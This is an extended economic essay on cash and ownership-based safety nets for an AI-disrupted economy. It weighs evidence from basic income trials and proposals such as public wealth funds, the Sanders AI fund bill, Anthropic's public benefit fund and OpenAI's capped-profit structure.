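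The trial also tested a payment added to household earnings, and nearly three-quarters of the comparison group told interviewers they had work. Somebody who has lost a $60,000 job and has only the $12,000 is in a very different position, and a result about working an hour less each week is irrelevant to them.

#### Health, savings and children

Recipients were happier in the first year, but by the second year the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and by the end the estimates were slightly negative. The same team's companion papers found this pattern for stress, mental health and food security too. Miller and colleagues (2025) used surveys as well as blood tests and similar measures, and found no improvement in physical health. They could rule out even a small one. The share of recipients reporting a disability was 4.2 percentage points above a base of 31%, perhaps because they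 saw doctors more often, but the difference was no longer clear by the final survey.

Bartik and colleagues (2025) found no substantial change in recipients' net worth or in how often they fell behind on debts. Krause and colleagues (2025) found that parents spent more on their children but reported more stress and developmental difficulties in them, possibly because they were watching them more closely. The children did not do substantially better at school. Broockman and colleagues (2024) found no effect on political views or voting.

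People may have got used to the money, which is how Vivalt and colleagues explain the fading happiness. Inflation probably played some part too. American consumer prices rose by about 18% during the trial, so the last $1,000 payment bought what about $850 had bought at the start.

These results are disappointing if one expects cash to change the course of people's lives, as some advocates did. But a universal income for an economy short of work has the more modest purpose of letting people keep buying things, and recipients did buy more. The true increase was probably well above the reported $284 a month, since they neither saved the rest of the payment nor gave up that much in earnings, and surveys usually miss some spending.

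### Smaller American pilots

More than 250 guaranteed-income pilots have run in 40 states and the District of Columbia over the past decade, according to the Economic Security Project's *Right on Time*, published in August 2026. "Guaranteed income" usually means regular cash for a chosen group of poorer people, so hardly any of these pilots were universal. The Economic Security Project campaigns for such payments and argues in the report that they help families through life transitions. Its co-founder Chris Hughes, who also co-founded Facebook, told OPB that a guaranteed income "will not work alone", because $500 or $1,000 a month is far too little to cover rising costs like housing.

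Vivalt and colleagues compare their results with those of four other American programmes.

| Programme | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | $400 a month for ten months | No significant effect on jobs or hours |
| Baby's First Years, four cities | $333 a month for six years to new mothers | No effect on mothers' employment |
| Compton Pledge, California | About $450 a month for two years | Moderate fall in other income |
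| One-off payments in 2020 and 2021 | $500 or $2,000 | Small fall in earnings, none in employment |

The payments were smaller or lasted less time than OpenResearch's, which may fully explain the weaker effects. Another possibility is that surveys understate how much people cut back on work. In the OpenResearch trial, the effect on employment was nearly three times as large in payroll records as in surveys.

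Some pilots have reported much better results. Santens (2026), in *ITSA Newsletter*, a round-up by a UBI campaigner, says that a pilot in Somerville raised incomes by more than the payments. The reliability of such a result depends on the comparison group. In the OpenResearch trial, average household income among people who got only $50 a month rose from about $29,900 before enrolment to $48,200 later. Without those 2,000 people for comparison, the $1,000 payments would have seemed to cause a large rise in earnings.

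Recent pilots suggest that cash can help people in ways that are hard to measure. In Ann Arbor, 100 low-income entrepreneurs got $528 a month for two years and spent it mostly on necessities. Their food and housing security has not measurably improved so far, but they felt differently about their lives and work, according to the University of Michigan's *What a guaranteed income pilot reveals about gig workers in Ann Arbor*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, pilots with funding from Google paid about $1,300 a month for a year. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), Eli Tan, a New York Times reporter who followed some of the recipients, describes how parents took their children to a birthday party at an amusement park for the first time. One mother, who was attending community college, used the money to help take in her own mother and sister.

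Help like hers rarely shows up in a pilot's results, because researchers survey recipients and not their relatives. Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here's How People Spend It* makes the same point about money that recipients gave to friends and family. If everyone had a payment, fewer relatives would need help, so this benefit would be smaller in a universal programme.

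### Payments for people who lose work to AI

In 2026 two non-profits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, launched the AI Dividend, which pays $1,000 a month for a year to people who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* reports that it started with 25 to 50 recipients. The organisers had $300,000, enough for 25 people if nothing goes on running costs. They hoped to pay out $3 million in 2026, enough for 250 people, by pressing the big AI companies to contribute.

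The programme is too small to show much. Press reports called it a basic income, but the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026) disputes this because the programme does not meet its definition. A programme for displaced workers costs far less than a universal payment and, in the layoff model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, reduces the harm from each lost job, which a universal payment doesn't. But somebody has to decide whose job AI took. That is easy for a clerk whose employer installed a chatbot and cut staff in the same month, but harder for a graduate whom nobody hires and who has no dismissal letter to show. Young people like this graduate may be the ones AI hurts first, and a universal payment would reach them automatically.

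A bigger American trial has also begun. The ITSA Foundation, for which Santens writes, reports that 1,600 people in three rural counties are to get $1,500 a month for 16 months. That would cost about $38 million, roughly as much as the OpenResearch payments. If a good share of the recipients live in the same few towns, researchers may be able to learn how the payments affect local shops and rents, which they can't learn from scattered recipients in Dallas.

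### Whole villages in Kenya

The longest trial of a true UBI is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly pays every adult in some villages and none in others. It planned to give $25 million to more than 21,000 people (Linke, 2018, *12-year study looks at effects of universal basic income*). The research sample is 14,474 households in 295 villages, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* describes the three forms of payment.

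| Form of payment | Received after two years | What recipients expected next |
|---|---|---|
| $22.50 a month for 12 years | $540 | Ten more years of payments |
| $22.50 a month for 2 years | $540 | Nothing |
| $500 at once | $500 | Nothing |

The monthly sum is about two-thirds of Kenya's extreme poverty line of $33. In *Universal Basic Income*, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) compared the villages after two years, when all three groups had received roughly the same amount. Villages with the long-term income had more businesses and higher profits than villages without payments. People worked as much as before in total, but shifted from wage work to self-employment. They also found that the lump sum helped the local economy at least as much as the long-term income, while the two-year income helped noticeably less.

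People who had received the same money acted differently because of what they expected to receive later. The researchers explain this by the cost of starting something. Suppose it takes $300 to stock a small shop. The lump sum covers that on the first day, but at $22.50 a month it takes every payment for 14 months. People who know the income will continue can put all of it into the shop and live on later payments, whereas people whose income is about to stop have reason to save some.

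This result means that a UBI pilot lasting a year or two can miss much of what a lasting payment does. It is less clear how far the result applies to a rich country with AI. A Kenyan village with few shops has room for another one, and $300 is enough to open it, but in the American trial, $36,000 over three years produced few new businesses.

The pandemic then exposed the trial villages to something like a sudden shortage of work. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020) report in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* that recipients were modestly less likely to go hungry, fall ill or be depressed than people in other villages, but lost the extra income from their new businesses. The payment reduced hardship without making up for the lost income, and it would probably do the same for people who lose their earnings to AI.

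#### What happens to the neighbours

In a separate trial, described in *General equilibrium effects of cash transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) also looked at people who got nothing. They studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households, spread at random across 653 Kenyan villages. The payments came to over 15% of the local economy's yearly output, enough to affect everyone. Recipients spent more, and so did their neighbours, because the money went to local shops and workers. Each dollar raised local output by about $2.50, and prices barely rose. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in prices near the UBI villages either, but their estimates could have missed a meaningful one, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study*.

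The $2.50 is good evidence that cash can revive a poor place with idle shops and underused workers, but the dollars came from donors abroad. A tax-funded national UBI would add much less to demand, because taxpayers would have less to spend. Edward Miguel, one of the researchers, says in a lecture for the International Growth Centre (IGC, 2025) that cash can also affect politics, social norms and even armed conflict. Paying a whole country for decades could well do so, but we can learn little about this from a one-off payment to scattered households.

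### Finland, Alaska and the Marshall Islands

Finland ran the best-known national trial. From January 2017 the state paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month for two years, as Fortune (2017) reported. It subtracted the payment from their existing benefits, so most were not much richer at first. The main change was that they kept the €560 if they found a job. Kela, the state agency that ran the trial, wanted to know whether this would make people keener to work.

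Recipients in Finland's basic income trial worked an average of 78 days between November 2017 and October 2018, about six more than the comparison group, according to final results published in 2020 by Kela, the social insurance agency. Stricter rules for ordinary unemployment benefits came in during that period and affected the two groups differently, so the payment may not explain the whole difference. Recipients also reported being more satisfied with their lives, though fewer than a third of them answered the survey. The trial is a fair test of whether losing benefits keeps people out of jobs. If there are no jobs to take, a stronger incentive to work matters little, and only the finding on satisfaction would still be relevant.

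Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, out of a fund built on oil money. The payment was $1,606 in 2019, or about $134 a month. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the dividend began. The share of people with a job was no different, but the share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points (17%) higher in Alaska.

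Jones and Marinescu think two effects cancelled out. Some people used the dividend to work less, but everyone's spending created jobs, especially in businesses that serve local customers and face no outside competition. A lottery-style trial like OpenResearch's would detect only the first effect. Their study is the strongest evidence that a permanent, universal payment needn't shrink employment, although the dividend is only about an eighth of $1,000 a month.

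The second effect also depends on businesses hiring people when they get more customers. If a restaurant meets extra demand with robots, the dividend adds to the restaurant's sales but not to anybody's wages. In an economy where machines do most of the work, Alaska's result on jobs would no longer hold, even if the dividend were just as good for the people who spend it.

The Marshall Islands, in the Pacific, began the newest national scheme in November 2025. It pays citizens about $200 every three months, whatever their income. *Beyond Cash*, an article by Nematova and Ryu for the United Nations Development Programme, reports that 40,714 people received $215.85 each in August 2026. That payment came to about $8.8 million. The number of recipients equalled 96% of the population counted in the 2021 census, so the scheme is close to universal in practice.

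Nobody yet knows what the money has done. Nematova and Ryu point out that governments count registrations and deliveries, which are poor measures of whether families eat better or worry less. The islands lost a fifth of their population between 2011 and 2021, mostly to emigration. At about $67 a month, in a country with high prices and few jobs, the payment seems unlikely to persuade many people to stay. But a scheme that pays people when local jobs are scarce is worth watching, and if the government tracks household spending, it could fill a gap that short trials leave.

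Taiwan plans in its 2027 budget to pay every resident an "AI dividend" of NT$10,000, or roughly $300, according to Santens. A single payment of that size is closer to a tax rebate than to an income.

### From a trial to a programme that taxpayers fund

Participants in the American trial earned about 16 cents less for each dollar they received. If every adult responded the same way to $3.24 trillion of payments, earnings would fall by about $520 billion, or 1.7% of output.

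This sum leaves out the tax that most adults would also pay. As in the earlier example with a flat tax, people on low and middle incomes would end up richer and those on high incomes poorer. People tend to work less when they become richer and more when they become poorer. In the OpenResearch trial, participants with higher incomes cut their work by more than the poorest did, so taking money from richer people might add more work than giving it to poorer people removes. But the tax would also take a share of each extra dollar anyone earned, which is a reason to work less. The trial can't be used to measure the size of this effect, because no one in it paid a tax to fund the payments.

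Economists use models of the whole economy to combine these effects, and the results depend on their assumptions. In 2017 the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published estimates from a model in which output depends mainly on how much people spend. In that model, paying every American adult $1,000 a month made the economy about 12.6% larger after eight years if the government borrowed the money. If taxes on households paid for it, the basic version showed no growth, because the government took back what it gave. A version that allowed for poorer people spending more of each dollar did show growth, but less than with borrowing.

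*Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment* (Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández, 2024) models how a basic income affects the supply of labour and skills. People in the model work, save, go to college and invest in their children's skills, and the government taxes them to pay every household an income at the poverty line. Most adults alive when the scheme starts would vote for it, especially older workers without a degree, but later generations would be worse off under it. Higher taxes make education less worthwhile, so people acquire fewer skills and earn less, and tax rates then have to rise further.

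Daruich and Fernández also modelled automation that makes people more likely to lose their work. This made a UBI more attractive, mainly as a temporary measure for people whose skills were out of date and who were too old to retrain. That is a reasonable case for a UBI during a transition. Neither their model nor the Roosevelt Institute's describes an economy in which human work has lost most of its value. In that economy, a tax that discourages people from studying for jobs would do less damage, because there would be fewer jobs to study for. The Roosevelt Institute's result would be less likely to hold, because it depends on firms hiring unused workers when spending rises.

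### Purpose and status

Many people object to universal income because they think work gives people a routine, colleagues and a sense that others need them, and a cheque provides none of these. If they are right, a society could keep everyone fed and housed and still make many of them miserable.

The OpenResearch trial offers limited support for this. Recipients who worked less did not become clearly unhappier, but by the second year they were no happier either, though extra leisure and spending might have been expected to help. Their phone diaries showed no real change in the time they spent with friends or children. Only time with their boss fell noticeably, and that may have been chance. Vivalt and colleagues stress that participants chose time off freely and so must value it highly. But choosing to leave a tiring job is very different from being unable to find work, which the trial did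 not study.

A trial in Bangladesh separates the effects of work and money more directly. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, assigned 745 Rohingya refugees, who had almost no chance of regular work, to one of three groups. One group got a simple paid job, another got the same weekly amount in cash without a job, and the third got neither. The job improved wellbeing substantially more than the cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay.

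The finding supports the critics, but the 66% also help the case for a universal income. If people value an occupation enough to do it unpaid, they can have purpose without a wage, provided they have another way to pay the rent. Kenyan villagers with a 12-year income moved into running their own businesses. Ireland's basic income for the arts is more deliberate. It gives 2,000 artists €325 a week for three years, according to the ITSA Foundation, so that they can go on making work that the market may not pay for.

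Unlike artists, a middle-aged insurance clerk may not already know what they want to do all day. A research team organised the refugees' work and gave it to them. Cash makes it easier for people to take part in activities, but if AI takes most paid work, somebody would also have to organise those activities on a vast scale, through sports clubs, care for neighbours, local projects or whatever else people find worth doing.

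Status is harder to replace. All the trials took place where most adults still worked or wanted to, so a person without a job could feel like a failure beside an employed neighbour. That shame might fade if hardly anyone had a job, as it does for pensioners. But the few people who still had important work, and those who owned the machines, might instead look down on everyone else. A trial that pays a few thousand people for a few years can't show which is more likely.

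## Giving people shares instead of cash

Sam Altman helped start the trial that paid $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois, but by 2026 he wanted people to own part of what AI produces. Under universal basic capital, each citizen personally owns assets such as company shares, while in a public wealth fund the state holds the assets and pays citizens the returns or spends them on public services.

Shares appeal most to people who expect AI to move income from workers to owners. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, average income is a third higher than it would be without AI, but income from capital is 83% higher. Shares that would pay $12,000 a year without AI would pay about $22,000, while a $12,000 cheque that rose in line with average income would reach $16,000.

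A government could also pay the $22,000 in cash by taxing capital income at a constant rate and dividing the revenue. Shares have a clearer advantage when a company is valuable but makes no profit. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives Anthropic's closing price on 20 November 2026 as $88.91 a share. That price values the company at roughly $1.6 trillion, although it made an operating loss in the third quarter. A yearly tax of 2.5% of its value, payable in new shares, would have raised about $40 billion, or $150 for each American adult.

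### The American Equity Fund

Altman (2021) proposed a tax of this kind on all large companies. He argued that companies can disguise, delay or offshore their profits, whereas everyone who owns a share wants its price to rise. His forecast of about $13,500 a year for each adult, which also relied on a land tax, breaks down as follows.

| | Value in 2021 | After doubling, then losing 15% | Tax at 2.5% | For each adult |
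|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | $50 trillion | $85 trillion | $2.13 trillion | $8,500 in shares |
| Land | $30 trillion | $51 trillion | $1.28 trillion | $5,100 in cash |
| Together | $80 trillion | $136 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $13,600 |

The arithmetic is right, but people would get only $425 a month in cash and would have to sell shares to spend more. The $13,600 total is also in 2031 dollars. Altman assumed company values would double because they had doubled in an average decade over the past century, and inflation accounted for part of that growth. If prices rose 2.5% a year over the decade, $13,600 would buy what $10,600 bought in 2021.

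The 15% allowance for lower values looks too small for companies as well as for land. Suppose a company pays its investors 3% of its value each year in dividends and share buy-backs. If it also issues 2.5% more shares to the public every year, each old share loses about 2.5% of its value a year. Investors who want the same return as before then need a payout of 5.5%, so they will pay only 55% of the old price. If companies lost 45% of their value and land lost a third, as in the earlier example of the taxed plot, the payment would be about $9,500. Investors might accept lower returns because every large company would owe the tax, so the payment would probably be between $9,500 and $13,600.

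The timing is a bigger problem. Altman wanted to phase the tax in and charge the full rate only after the economy had grown by 50%, growth that he noted had taken 13 years up to 2019. For that to happen within a decade, the economy would have to grow by 4.1% a year from the day the law passed. Yet he presented $13,500 as what people would receive even without faster growth.

Altman was more worried that the tax would discourage investment. A company with $10 billion in the bank would owe $250 million in shares on that money every year, but could avoid this by handing the cash to its shareholders instead of building something with it. He wanted the rate to stay well below companies' average growth, and suggested a constitutional amendment to stop voters from raising it too far. He would tax companies that moved abroad according to how much of their revenue came from America.

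People could not sell or borrow against their future payments, but they could sell the shares once they had them. If the shares earned 5% a year after the tax, someone who received $8,500 of them each year and kept them all would have about $280,000 after 20 years, while someone who sold them would have none. If everybody kept theirs, the public would own 22% of the taxed companies after ten years at the full rate, and half of them after 28. Families short of rent money can't wait that long, so many of the shares would end up with richer buyers.

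### From company shares to computing power

In 2024 Altman suggested "universal basic compute". Everybody would get a share of the computing power behind a future model, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. He returned to the idea on Theo Von's podcast in July 2025 (also covered in Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as 'this weird emergent thing'*). He doubted that just getting monthly cheques would be good for people and said he would want a share that could grow in value, according to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*. His example was a trillion tokens for each of the world's eight billion people, which he called "universal basic wealth".

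The trillion tokens per person can only be an illustration. At $1 per million tokens, a trillion would cost $1 million, and giving that many to everyone would cost more than 60 times the world's yearly output. If token prices fell 13-fold a year, as the price of a given level of AI performance has, the same trillion would be worth about $455 after three years. A fixed number of tokens would therefore lose nearly all its value, while a fixed percentage of the world's computing power would grow with the total. Few people could use either themselves, so most would sell to businesses and end up with a cash income that changed with the market.

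In *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson*, a podcast interview released on 29 April 2026, Altman said he no longer believed in UBI "as much as I once did" and proposed "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else" (quoted in nicolleweeks, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*). Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* reports that he still thought fixed payments could be useful. But he expected AI to upset the balance between labour and capital, and wanted people to share in the gains together.

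Others have also moved toward shares without giving up on cash. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei names universal capital accounts as an alternative to UBI. That month President Trump said that "pieces could be given to the American public", and that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss government stakes. Support for these ideas comes from self-interest as well as principle. A company can give away shares without spending cash, and Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) describes the leaders who float such ideas as keenly aware that the politics of extreme wealth could turn dangerous.

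### How much control citizens would get

Philip Trammell and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), order these schemes by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that produces their income, from least to most. Trammell also argued that capital could end up with nearly all income.

| Scheme | Who owns the capital | What citizens control |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Nothing |
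| UBI | Private owners | Votes for a government that can tax and regulate firms at home |
| Public wealth fund | The state | Votes for a government that is also a shareholder, wherever the firm moves |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Their own shares, with or without votes |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Each citizen | Equipment they can direct, shut down or destroy |

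The order isn't strict. A state fund that uses its votes aggressively could influence companies more than millions of small shareholders who never vote, and personal shares may carry no votes. Trammell and Ho admit that kill switches sound cartoonish and would be dangerous if done badly, but include kill switches as an example of a very strong form of control.

They care about control for a historical reason. Workers gained political power after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers needed them, and a strike could stop a factory. People whose labour is worth little cannot make that threat, so a state could stop their payments. Being able to switch off some of the robots would give them a power similar to striking. However, rich countries already pay pensioners and disabled people whose work nobody relies on, and Trammell and Ho see no reason this must end.

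Even if control matters, the state could hand out cash and let people choose whether to buy voting shares, a family farm or nothing at all. Trammell and Ho compare this to the old question of whether to give poor people money or food stamps, and they see three reasons why a state might provide the capital itself. People may save too little or invest badly because they are used to living off their work. Widespread ownership may also protect society as a whole, since a few people who controlled self-replicating drones could threaten it. Finally, a large fund can do things that small investors can't, such as buying into private companies or voting a big block of shares.

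Of these, the case for protecting everyone else is the strongest, because it can hold even if each person handles money well. If I sell my votes to a billionaire, I get the money and my neighbours share the risk. But this argument supports only voting shares that people can't sell. Many of the proposals offer shares without votes or let people sell them.

### OpenAI's fund and the Sanders bill

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would include people who own no shares today. According to Fortune (2026), the government would manage the fund nationally, AI companies would provide part of the starting money, and the fund would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". It gives no size or contribution rate for the fund,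 so nobody can work out what a citizen would receive or what OpenAI would owe. It does offer research grants of up to $100,000 for work on this and related ideas.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, the text of which Senator Bernie Sanders released on 18 June. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in shares, giving the public a 50% stake. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business, so that only the AI business owed the tax. Each year the government could spend 5% of the shares' average market value on payments to taxpayers and on areas such as education, health care and housing.

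Sanders estimated the first payments at about $1,000 a person. For 340 million Americans that is $340 billion a year, so at 5% the fund would have to hold about $7 trillion of shares. Half of Anthropic would supply roughly $0.8 trillion of this. The rest would have to come from OpenAI and from the AI businesses of much larger companies, and we can only guess what those businesses are worth on their own.

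The fund would struggle to find the cash, because it could not sell its shares and would have to rely on dividends. Paying out 5% of Anthropic's value each year would take more than $80 billion, but the company's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. Mowshowitz covers Anthropic's plans under the heading "There Will Be No Dividends". Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. If the law let the fund sell 5% of its shares each year, the fund could start making payments at once, but its stake would halve in about 14 years.

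Sanders probably accepts that cost because he wants shareholder votes as much as money. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund. Sanders said it could block decisions that lead to widespread job losses, and he considers this the main difference from what Altman wants.

Owning half of a company's shares would not always give the government half the votes, though. At Anthropic, Zinner explains, a single founders' share carries 50.1% of the general vote, which elects only three of the seven directors. A separate trust elects the other four. Unless the law overrode this arrangement, a government with half of every class of ordinary share would have about a quarter of the general vote. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

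### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced on 18 October 2026 that the company would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. According to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), the final prospectus, filed on 19 November, records the transfer as complete, which implies that stockholders approved it.

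The fund holds 846.8 million shares, worth $70 billion at the offer price of $83. That was 5% of the company as of June and is slightly less now, because Anthropic issued new shares when it went public. The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price passes a threshold. The first threshold is $124.50, 50% above the offer price, and each later one is 50% above the last. A threshold counts as passed only if the price closes above it on at least 90 of 120 trading days and averages above it over the final ten days. Anthropic compared the design to executive pay that grows with a company's value, except that the shares go to the public good.

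The table assumes that the board adds the full 2% every time, that the fund has given nothing away beforehand, and that it then sells 5% of its shares a year.

| Share price | Fund's stake | Value of the fund | Yearly payment if every American adult shared it | Or the number of people who could get $12,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | 4.6% | $70 billion | $13 | 290,000 |
| $124.50 | 6.5% | $150 billion | $28 | 630,000 |
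| $186.75 | 8.3% | $300 billion | $55 | 1.2 million |
| $280 | 10.1% | $550 billion | $102 | 2.3 million |

Anthropic has no plan to pay everyone. It mentions large donations to non-profits and "direct distributions to specific populations", and cites harm to workers from AI as an example of a problem that may need bolder action. The last column is therefore the fairer measure. Even at the offer price, the fund could support more than a thousand times as many people as the AI Dividend, the non-profit scheme for displaced workers, hoped to reach in 2026.

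This is philanthropy on Trammell and Ho's scale. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and its shares carry no votes. Anthropic's board decides on payments until it approves separate rules for the fund. Four managers will then take over: Amodei, fellow co-founders Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust that elects most of the board. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. It says about a fifth of its equity will go to public benefit, but that figure includes the founders' promises, which they could withdraw.

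### Tying a safety net to one industry

Critics can reasonably object that people who depend on AI shares would lose income whenever the market fell. A $240,000 account that pays out 5% a year provides $12,000, but if the shares halve in value, it provides only $6,000, while rent stays the same. If a fund bases its payments on its average value over five years, as the Sanders bill's use of an average might allow, a fall of half in the fifth year cuts the payment by only 10%. Holding a wider range of companies, as Altman's 2021 fund would have done, also reduces the risk.

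Supporters can reply that AI shares insure people against losing their jobs to AI. The companies behind the technology should be worth a lot if it takes over most jobs, and if it disappoints, their shares fall but people keep their wages. This insurance works only if AI companies or their suppliers keep a good part of the savings from automation. If rivals and open models push prices down to cost, AI could replace workers while its developers make hardly any profit, and a displaced worker's stake would be worth little. Shares in a broad mix of companies, including landlords and chip makers, would protect people in more of these cases than shares in AI developers alone. Anthropic's fund is the least diversified because it holds shares in only one company.

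### Taking half of a company

Requiring a company to hand over half its shares is much closer to seizing property than an ordinary tax is. The American constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. The Sanders bill calls the transfer a tax, which would require no compensation, but courts would have to decide whether it is one. Buying the shares would avoid the dispute but cost $7 trillion, nearly as much as all American taxes raise in a year.

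In economic terms, giving the government half of a company's dividends works much like raising the tax on its profits, of which the government already has a permanent claim to 21%. A tax that really came only once wouldn't discourage new investment, because anyone who bought new shares afterwards would pay a price that already allowed for the government's half.

But investors would have to believe the tax would not be repeated. Suppose they will put $100 into an AI company only if they expect $110 back. If they see a one-in-five chance that a later law takes half, their expected return drops to $99, and they won't invest unless the company would return about $122 without such a law. Start-ups could be hit harder. If they owed the tax on reaching $200 million in sales, their investors would lose half of every success and still bear the full loss on failures. Altman's yearly 2.5%, by contrast,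 would take little at first but discourage investment for as long as it lasted. The least harmful version would probably be a modest percentage, announced once and not changed afterward.

### Depending on the companies

The nicolleweeks essay argues that private schemes such as compute credits replace citizenship with dependence on a corporation, and that real redistribution needs public legislation and progressive taxes. This objection is strongest against compute, because a company that hands out access to its model can also decide what the model may do, how much it costs to run and when to retire it. Ordinary shares are safer because company law protects them and owners can sell them to anyone. The objection also applies less to OpenAI's fund than to Altman's tokens, because the fund would be a public body.

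Shares create a subtler kind of dependence, because a country that lives on AI dividends has a reason to protect AI profits, even when they come from high prices or weak safety rules. Altman saw an advantage in everyone wanting share prices to rise. In the earlier example market, the monopolist that used AI made a profit of $900, and buyers had a consumer surplus of $450. If the public owned half of the monopolist, it would have $900 in total, half from profit and half from consumer surplus. If it owned the whole company, it would have $1,350. Under full competition, its shares would be worth nothing, but it would have a consumer surplus of $1,800.

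So owning a monopolist is a poor substitute for competition, at least when the buyers and the owners are the same people. It makes more sense when many customers live abroad or, as with a heavily taxed monopoly, when the poorest citizens can't afford the product. A public that controlled the company could also vote to lower its price, which supports giving the public the votes Sanders wants. The board he proposes would then have to choose between larger dividends and the jobs and low prices it was supposed to protect.

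### Dividends and wages

Paying every adult $12,000 a year would require a $65 trillion fund that paid out 5% annually. That is more than the $50 trillion at which Altman valued all American companies in 2021, and none of the proposals would create a fund near that size. If the government put 1% of output, about $307 billion, into a fund every year for 30 years and the fund earned 5% above inflation, it would hold about $20 trillion and could pay each adult $3,800 a year. People who lose their jobs in the next few years would need money long before the fund grew that large.

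Supporters of share ownership can fairly answer that a stake is meant to grow and need not be anyone's whole income. If AI succeeds as its makers expect, company values could rise far faster than 5% a year, and a fund that bought early would gain the most. This is a good reason to start a fund before the job losses come, while shares are cheaper and workers still pay tax. Anthropic's framework pairs investment accounts, which need years to grow, with wage insurance, which pays out immediately.

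## Whether companies and governments would keep paying

A fund that takes 30 years to grow, or a monthly cheque for life, needs somebody to keep paying long after making the promise. The better a company does, the more it costs the company to keep its promise. A government would have to keep taxing rich firms on behalf of people whose work those firms no longer need.

### Why a company prefers a tax on everyone

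Suppose two AI companies sell in the earlier market, where demand is P = 100 − Q and each company's marginal cost is $40 a unit. The state charges $6 a unit, first to only one company and then to both.

| | Price | Profit of the first company | Profit of the second | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $60 | $400 | $400 | $0 |
| Only the first company pays | $62 | $256 | $484 | $96 |
| Both pay | $64 | $324 | $324 | $216 |

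When the first company pays alone, it loses more than a third of its profit, and some of its customers move to its rival. It then has about half as much profit as the rival to spend on its next model. When both pay, each loses 19% of its profit, neither falls behind the other, and the state collects more than twice as much as when only one pays. Buyers cover part of the payment through the higher price.

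A company that gives money away voluntarily is in the same position as the company that pays alone. Its leaders can sincerely want higher taxes and still refuse to pay before their rivals do, much as firms in the layoff model keep automating even though they would all be better off if they all stopped. Investors add to the pressure because they can buy shares in a rival instead.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

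OpenAI did go first. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 to raise money for computing. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the caps would belong to the nonprofit.

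Scott Alexander guesses that Altman meant to pay out most of this money as a universal income. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he calls the design about as socially responsible as an AI company can get, but notes that the nonprofit's exact purpose was never clear. OpenAI didn't promise the public any cash, and its 2019 announcement warned that it might change the structure "as the world changes".

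The caps may already have been loosening. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, but OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, a tenfold cap becomes 25-fold after five years and more than 380-fold after twenty. An investor still below the cap would reach it only if the investment grew faster than 20% a year.

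When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024, it promised investors that it would remove the cap on their returns within two years, according to a Reuters report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*. That December, OpenAI (2024) wrote that in 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion, but big companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI. It said investors wanted to back it but needed "conventional equity" at this scale. In a letter that OpenAI (2025) published in May, Altman gave a different reason for removing the cap. He thought it had made sense when one company might dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies".

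Altman's reason is the weaker of the two. If competition keeps every company's profits modest, no investor reaches the cap, so keeping it costs them little. The cap was meant for the case where one company makes enormous profits. The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a similar point in his newsletter Obsolete, arguing that OpenAI would hardly have fought to remove the caps unless investors saw a real chance of reaching them. He also quotes Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, who argued that a limit of 100 times the investment didn't really stop OpenAI from raising money.

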